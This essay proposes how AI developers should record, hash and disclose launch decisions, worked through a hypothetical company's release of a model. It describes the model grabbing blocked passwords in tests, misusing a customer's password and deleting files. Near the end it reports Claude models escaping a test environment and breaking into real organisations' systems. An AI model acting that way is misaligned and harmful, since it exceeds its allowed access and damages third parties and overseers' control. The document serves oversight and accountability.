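The sample record below follows the ten questions that Brandes thinks every decision record must answer. A reader should be able to explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, repeat it, and challenge it, and Brandes justifies each question by asking which of these the reader could no longer do if the answer were left blank. The sample record has separate rows for the objection, the reply and the conditions for reversal.

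| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did someone propose? | The product team proposed releasing Brindle 5 to all paying customers, with long tasks switched on. |
| Why wasn't the answer obvious? | The measured rate is under the limit, but the plausible range goes above it. One engineer objects. |
| What evidence did the owner have? | The report on 400 runs, the six failed transcripts, and the security team's note on default settings. |
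| Who decided? | Gail Ferrant, head of deployment, 4 March 2027, 16:20. |
| Under what rule? | The safety framework: no more than 2% across the whole test. The rate was 1.5%. |
| Objection (received 3 March, 17:42) | "Four of the six failures came in the 80 runs that lasted over an hour. That is 5%, and long tasks are what we are selling. I expect a bigger test of long tasks to come out above 2%. Wait three weeks, or cap tasks at an hour." |
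| Reply | "In all six runs the model found a password in a file that our default settings block. I am relying on customers to leave the block on, and I don't know how many will. A one-hour cap would remove most of what they are paying for. We will run the bigger test after launch." |
| What did she approve, and until when? | Release to paying customers from 8 March. The approval lapses on 30 June unless someone renews it. |
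| What does the approval not establish? | That the model is safe with the block off, or that the rate on long tasks is below 2%. |
| What must stay true? | At least 95% of customers leave the block on. |
| Conditions for reversal | Brindle suspends long tasks if fewer than 95% of customers keep the block on, if the test of 1,000 long tasks due on 30 March comes out above 2%, or if staff confirm one case outside testing. The security lead on call can do this within 15 minutes. |
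| Can a reader repeat the decision? | The test, yes. The judgement about customers' settings, no. |
| Where can someone challenge it? | With the safety committee, or with the outside custodian if the complaint is about Ferrant. |

Ferrant's reply is awkward for Brindle because she admits that she had a commercial motive and didn't know something important. It is also the most useful entry. If a customer turns off the block in May and the model misuses a password, a reviewer without this record might conclude that nobody had considered this could happen. With the record, the reviewer can ask whether she had good grounds to rely on the block.

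The conditions contain numbers so that someone other than Ferrant can tell when they fail. A condition such as "We will monitor the situation closely" would pass Brandes's software checks, but nobody could tell from it when to act.

Brindle could also connect these conditions to software. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program that tracks what people in a conversation have committed themselves to. In a worked example, a product lead makes a decision and a colleague dissents. The program records that the colleague accepts the decision but has not withdrawn his argument. If anyone later withdraws an assumption behind the decision, the program flags the decision for review. At Brindle, such a program would flag the decision when the share of customers using the block fell below 95%.

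### What to record, who is named and who holds it

Ferrant's colleagues presumably argued about the launch between Tuesday and Thursday. The record leaves out most of that argument, as the Bank of England's transcripts do. A full recording might show that two other engineers shared Wrona's doubts and dropped them, which would be useful to a reviewer. But if the engineers had expected to be recorded, they might never have voiced those doubts. Newer staff would probably have held back the most, as they did at the Fed.

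Brindle could recover some of what is lost by asking each specialist to write two or three sentences before Ferrant states a preference. But people may then defend what they first wrote, like the students in Fehrler and Hughes's experiment who wouldn't give way while someone was watching. Specialists should therefore be free to withdraw a view by adding a line of explanation, and Brindle shouldn't count the change against them.

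Keeping Wrona's name secret also has drawbacks. Ferrant can't ask him directly what he means, so the custodian has to relay questions and answers. Ferrant may also give less weight to an unsigned objection, since she can't tell whether it comes from the person who designed the test. On a small team, she may guess who wrote it anyway. Wrona should be able to waive the protection, and to claim the objection later if he needs to prove he made it. Ferrant's name is not protected, because if both names were secret, nobody would be accountable for the result.

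The choice of custodian depends partly on which risks are more acceptable. Brindle can lose the record if it holds the only copy, but giving an outsider a full copy creates a second target for thieves, and somebody has to pay to guard it. In the example, Brindle keeps the full record, while the outsider keeps the original objection, the list of launches, and a hash.

The last choice is how courts may use the record. Allowing any use would give managers a reason to discourage objections, while banning all use would tempt Brindle to put its worst facts in the protected file. A compromise would let courts use the record against the company but not against the people who wrote it, unless they lied. Test reports and ordinary emails would get no new protection. Brindle's lawyers would still worry about Wrona's objection, so a missing record must be worse for the company than an embarrassing one.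 The law could require judges to presume that a company with no record of a launch had no answer to the objections.

### What a hash can and cannot show

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, gives 64 characters however long the file is. The smallest change to the file gives a completely different string. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a second file with the same hash.

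On 4 March Brindle computes the hash of its sealed record and sends the hash to the custodian, who dates it. If a reviewer obtains the record in 2029, she computes its hash again with the same formula and compares the result with the custodian's copy. If the two match, nobody has altered the record since the custodian received the hash. The custodian does not need to read the record for this check to work.

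A short record, such as "approved, no objections", is easy to guess, and anyone who guesses it can confirm the guess by computing the hash. Brindle should therefore add a long random number to the file before computing the hash, and keep that number with the record. It should also lodge a separate hash for each entry, with a random number in each entry. Otherwise, blacking out one technical detail in 2029 would change the hash of the whole file, and readers could no longer check the rest.

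The hash shows only that the text existed by Thursday evening. It can't be used to establish whether the record is true, because a false record can also be hashed, or when Ferrant made her decision, which might have been on Monday.

It also can't show that the record is complete. Brindle could write a careful version and a reckless one, lodge a hash of each, and later produce whichever suited it. The custodian can prevent this by accepting only one numbered hash for each launch, but a single record can still leave things out. Brandes relies on a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under audit cannot show that nothing is missing. Wrona's separate copy partly fills that gap.

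Finally, the custodian can't rebuild a lost file from its hash. If Brindle deletes the record, it can't claim that it never made one, but the hash won't show what the record said. For the most dangerous decisions, the custodian should therefore hold a full sealed copy.

### What candour costs the engineer

A rough calculation shows which of these protections would matter most to Wrona. For each possible reader, multiply the chance that the reader learns he wrote the objection by the harm that would follow, then discount for the wait:

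expected cost = chance × harm ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

The total is the sum over all readers. Suppose Brindle holds a record that names him, courts can use it freely, and the public can read it after five years. The invented numbers below measure harm in months of pay, discounted at 20% a year.

- His manager has a 90% chance of learning his name at once, and the average harm is 6 months' pay. The expected cost is 5.4.
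- Opposing lawyers have a 10% chance of learning it after two years, with a harm of 10. The expected cost is 0.7.
- The public is certain to learn it after five years, with a harm of 1. The expected cost is 0.4.

Each row of the next table changes this design in one respect, except the last, which combines two changes.

| Design | Manager | Court | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
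| Public waits 10 years | 5.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| Use limit cuts the harm in court from 10 to 2 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Ban on retaliation halves the harm from his manager | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Custodian withholds his name, so his manager's chance falls to 40% | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Ban on retaliation and withheld name | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

Withholding Wrona's name from his manager reduces the expected harm to him more than any other single change, and doubling the public delay does almost nothing. This order is fairly robust to different numbers, because the manager reads the objection first and can do the most damage. Given the harms assumed here, Wrona would worry more about the court than about his manager only if he thought disclosure in court was almost 80% likely.

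Ferrant's case differs because her superiors already know that she approved the launch and would learn little from the record. Suppose she faces the same 10% chance of disclosure in court, with a harm of 60 months' pay, and a certain harm of 5 months' pay when the public reads the record. Her expected cost is 6.2. A use limit that cut the harm in court to 12 would reduce her expected cost to 2.8, while a ten-year delay in public release would reduce it only to 5.0. A duty that copied only the Fed's long delay would therefore help neither of them much, since Ferrant needs the use limit and Wrona needs protection from his manager.

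The calculation leaves out the possibility that Wrona will share the blame for an accident if he never objected. It also treats fear as proportional to risk, which it often isn't. If even one colleague lost a job after objecting, that could influence him more than any promise the company made.

### Is five years the right delay?

Some central banks wait much longer than the Fed to release their records. The European Central Bank keeps its Governing Council's records closed for thirty years, as Mondo Visione reported when the Bank of England commissioned its review.

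That review's method is more useful than its answer of five to ten years. Warsh based the delay on how long the matters under discussion usually last. British business cycles since 1955 had lasted about six years on average, and members of the Bank's rate-setting committee had served about five. Warsh thought that if transcripts appeared while interest rates were still rising, members might cling to what they had said earlier. He also thought the public could judge members better once the cycle was over, preferably while they still cared about their reputations. British financial cycles had lasted about thirteen years, and he gave this some weight but thought it unnecessary to wait that long.

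The same method gives a much shorter delay for an AI launch. It makes sense to measure the delay by how long the model, and perhaps its successor, stays in use. Anthropic replaced its May 2025 safety policy after nine months, and a model may not last much longer. By 2032, Ferrant's reasons for trusting a default setting on Brindle 5 will interest historians but probably won't help anyone launch a model. However, Wrona may still work for Ferrant, or want a job from one of her friends, long after Brindle has retired the model.

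The delay should therefore vary by reader and by part of the record. A supervisor should be able to read everything immediately. Other developers could get the test findings, without names, after three months or as soon as Brindle fixed the weakness. The public could read the objection, the reply and the reasons after 18 months. Wrona's name could stay confidential for five years, or longer if he wished. The 18-month limit is a guess, as the Fed's five years was, and a legislature should plan to revise it.

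An event could also end the delay early. Under the Presidential Records Act, as reproduced by the National Archives, a restriction lapses if the former president waives it or has already published the information. A similar rule for companies would open the relevant entries whenever an executive defended a launch by describing how the company had decided on it. This would prevent Brindle from quoting only the flattering parts of its record. Withdrawing the model is a less reliable trigger, because a company could keep an old model running for one customer to postpone disclosure. There should always be a final date for disclosure as well.

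Publication has a further drawback when the objection is about a rare disaster. Warsh considered whether the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for unlikely threats to the financial system, should publish transcripts too. He observed that if its members do their jobs well, their greatest fears will mostly not come true, and he doubted that publishing their discussions would make them more accountable. Similarly, an engineer who warns of a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe will usually look like an alarmist 18 months later, whether or not the warning was sound. Wrona partly avoided this problem by making a second, smaller prediction that a bigger test of long tasks would come out above 2%, a result that will be known by 30 March.

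### A subpoena for the sealed record

In September 2027 a customer sues Brindle because the model deleted its files, and asks the court for the record. Neither the release schedule nor Brindle's contract with the custodian would keep the record from the judge. Even restricted presidential records can be obtained with a valid subpoena, subject to privilege. Until a legislature passes a use limit, Wrona has to assume that a hostile lawyer may read his objection within a couple of years, and Brindle should tell him so before he writes it.

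A statute could borrow the cockpit procedure, with the test report and other ordinary evidence taking the place of the published transcript. Wrona's name could usually be withheld, since the customer needs to prove that someone warned Brindle, not who did. Ferrant's reply would probably be disclosed, because nothing else shows what she was relying on. The design protects Wrona reasonably well here, but Ferrant must rely on the rule against using the record against its authors.

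A court could demand Wrona's original from this outsider, who holds it as well as the hash. An outsider who held only the hash would have no original to hand over.

### A decision made over dinner

Suppose Ferrant and the chief executive had agreed on the launch over dinner on 1 March, the night before the test results arrived. She would then have written her reply to Wrona to defend a choice she had already made.

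A ban on such conversations would be unrealistic. Warsh recalled no attempt by members to avoid the transcripts as such during his time at the Fed. But members discussed policy more or less continuously, often in twos and threes in the hallway. People who work in the same office all day will do this even more.

The duty could instead require Ferrant to list any earlier conversation in which someone with authority had committed to a date, and to include copies of the relevant messages. It could also cover private apps. The May 2026 order against the White House covers Signal messages, according to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). But the Presidential Records Act allows 20 days for forwarding, so a message sent on 1 March could reach the file on 21 March, almost two weeks after the launch. A company would therefore need to collect messages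 before launching.

None of this would reveal a dinner that nobody mentioned in writing, but Ferrant would still have to answer the point about long tasks, and might find that she couldn't. The design can expose an owner who ignores an objection, though an owner with a closed mind could still go undetected by answering it well.

### A decision made in hours

At 02:10 on Friday 19 March, the engineer on call receives an alert that Brindle 5 may have used a customer's password without permission. She must decide whether to suspend long tasks while she investigates.

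Under Ferrant's record, Brindle suspends long tasks only after staff confirm a case, and at 02:10 nobody has confirmed anything. This flaw is common because people who write conditions in advance tend to assume the evidence will be clear. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading at a level set beforehand, when everyone was calm. A better condition would have suspended long tasks after any alert that staff couldn't explain within 30 minutes, much like OpenAI's new rule.

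The recording duty should let the engineer stop the tasks first and write about it later. If she wants to continue them, she should first have to send the custodian a few lines on what she has seen, why she thinks it is safe to go on, and when she will check again. This rule will cause some unnecessary stops, and customers could lose a night's work each time.

A fuller account can follow. Brandes's one-day limit is fine for a planned launch, but this engineer may know the outcome by morning, so her later account should be separate from the note she wrote at 02:10 and shouldn't introduce new grounds. American courts hold government agencies to a similar standard. In 2020, as Brandes recounts, the Supreme Court ruled that an agency may elaborate on its original reasons but may not supply new ones.

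Companies make some decisions in hours only because they didn't schedule more time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long it spends building and how long it spends checking. If Brindle's checks shrank from three weeks to two days over several launches, outsiders could see that without reading its decision records.

### A choice made by AI agents

By the summer, Brindle has an AI agent that decides which new customers can use long tasks, based on their security settings. It makes 3,000 of these decisions a week, too many for anyone to write a record of each, and most don't need one. Brandes thinks a decision record is necessary only where something was unsettled, and that an ordinary log is enough when a clear rule decides the matter.

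The instruction to the agent does need a record, with a named owner and an expiry date, as in the proposed register. But the instruction may not cover every customer's situation. For example, a hospital might have turned off Brindle's block because its own controls are stronger. If the agent grants access anyway, it makes the kind of choice that the duty covers, without any person deciding. The instruction could require the agent to refer unusual cases to a human, but the agent would have to recognise them. Brindle would need to check a random sample of the cases the agent treated as routine to find out how often it missed an unusual one.

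An hourly hash of the monitoring system's logs would show whether anyone, including the agent, had changed them since, but not whether the agent's written explanation gave the real cause of what it did. The agent's explanation therefore can't replace the owner's.

Complete logs are still worth having, because a company can search them for events that nobody noticed. After OpenAI disclosed its July 2026 incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company and broken into real organisations' systems.
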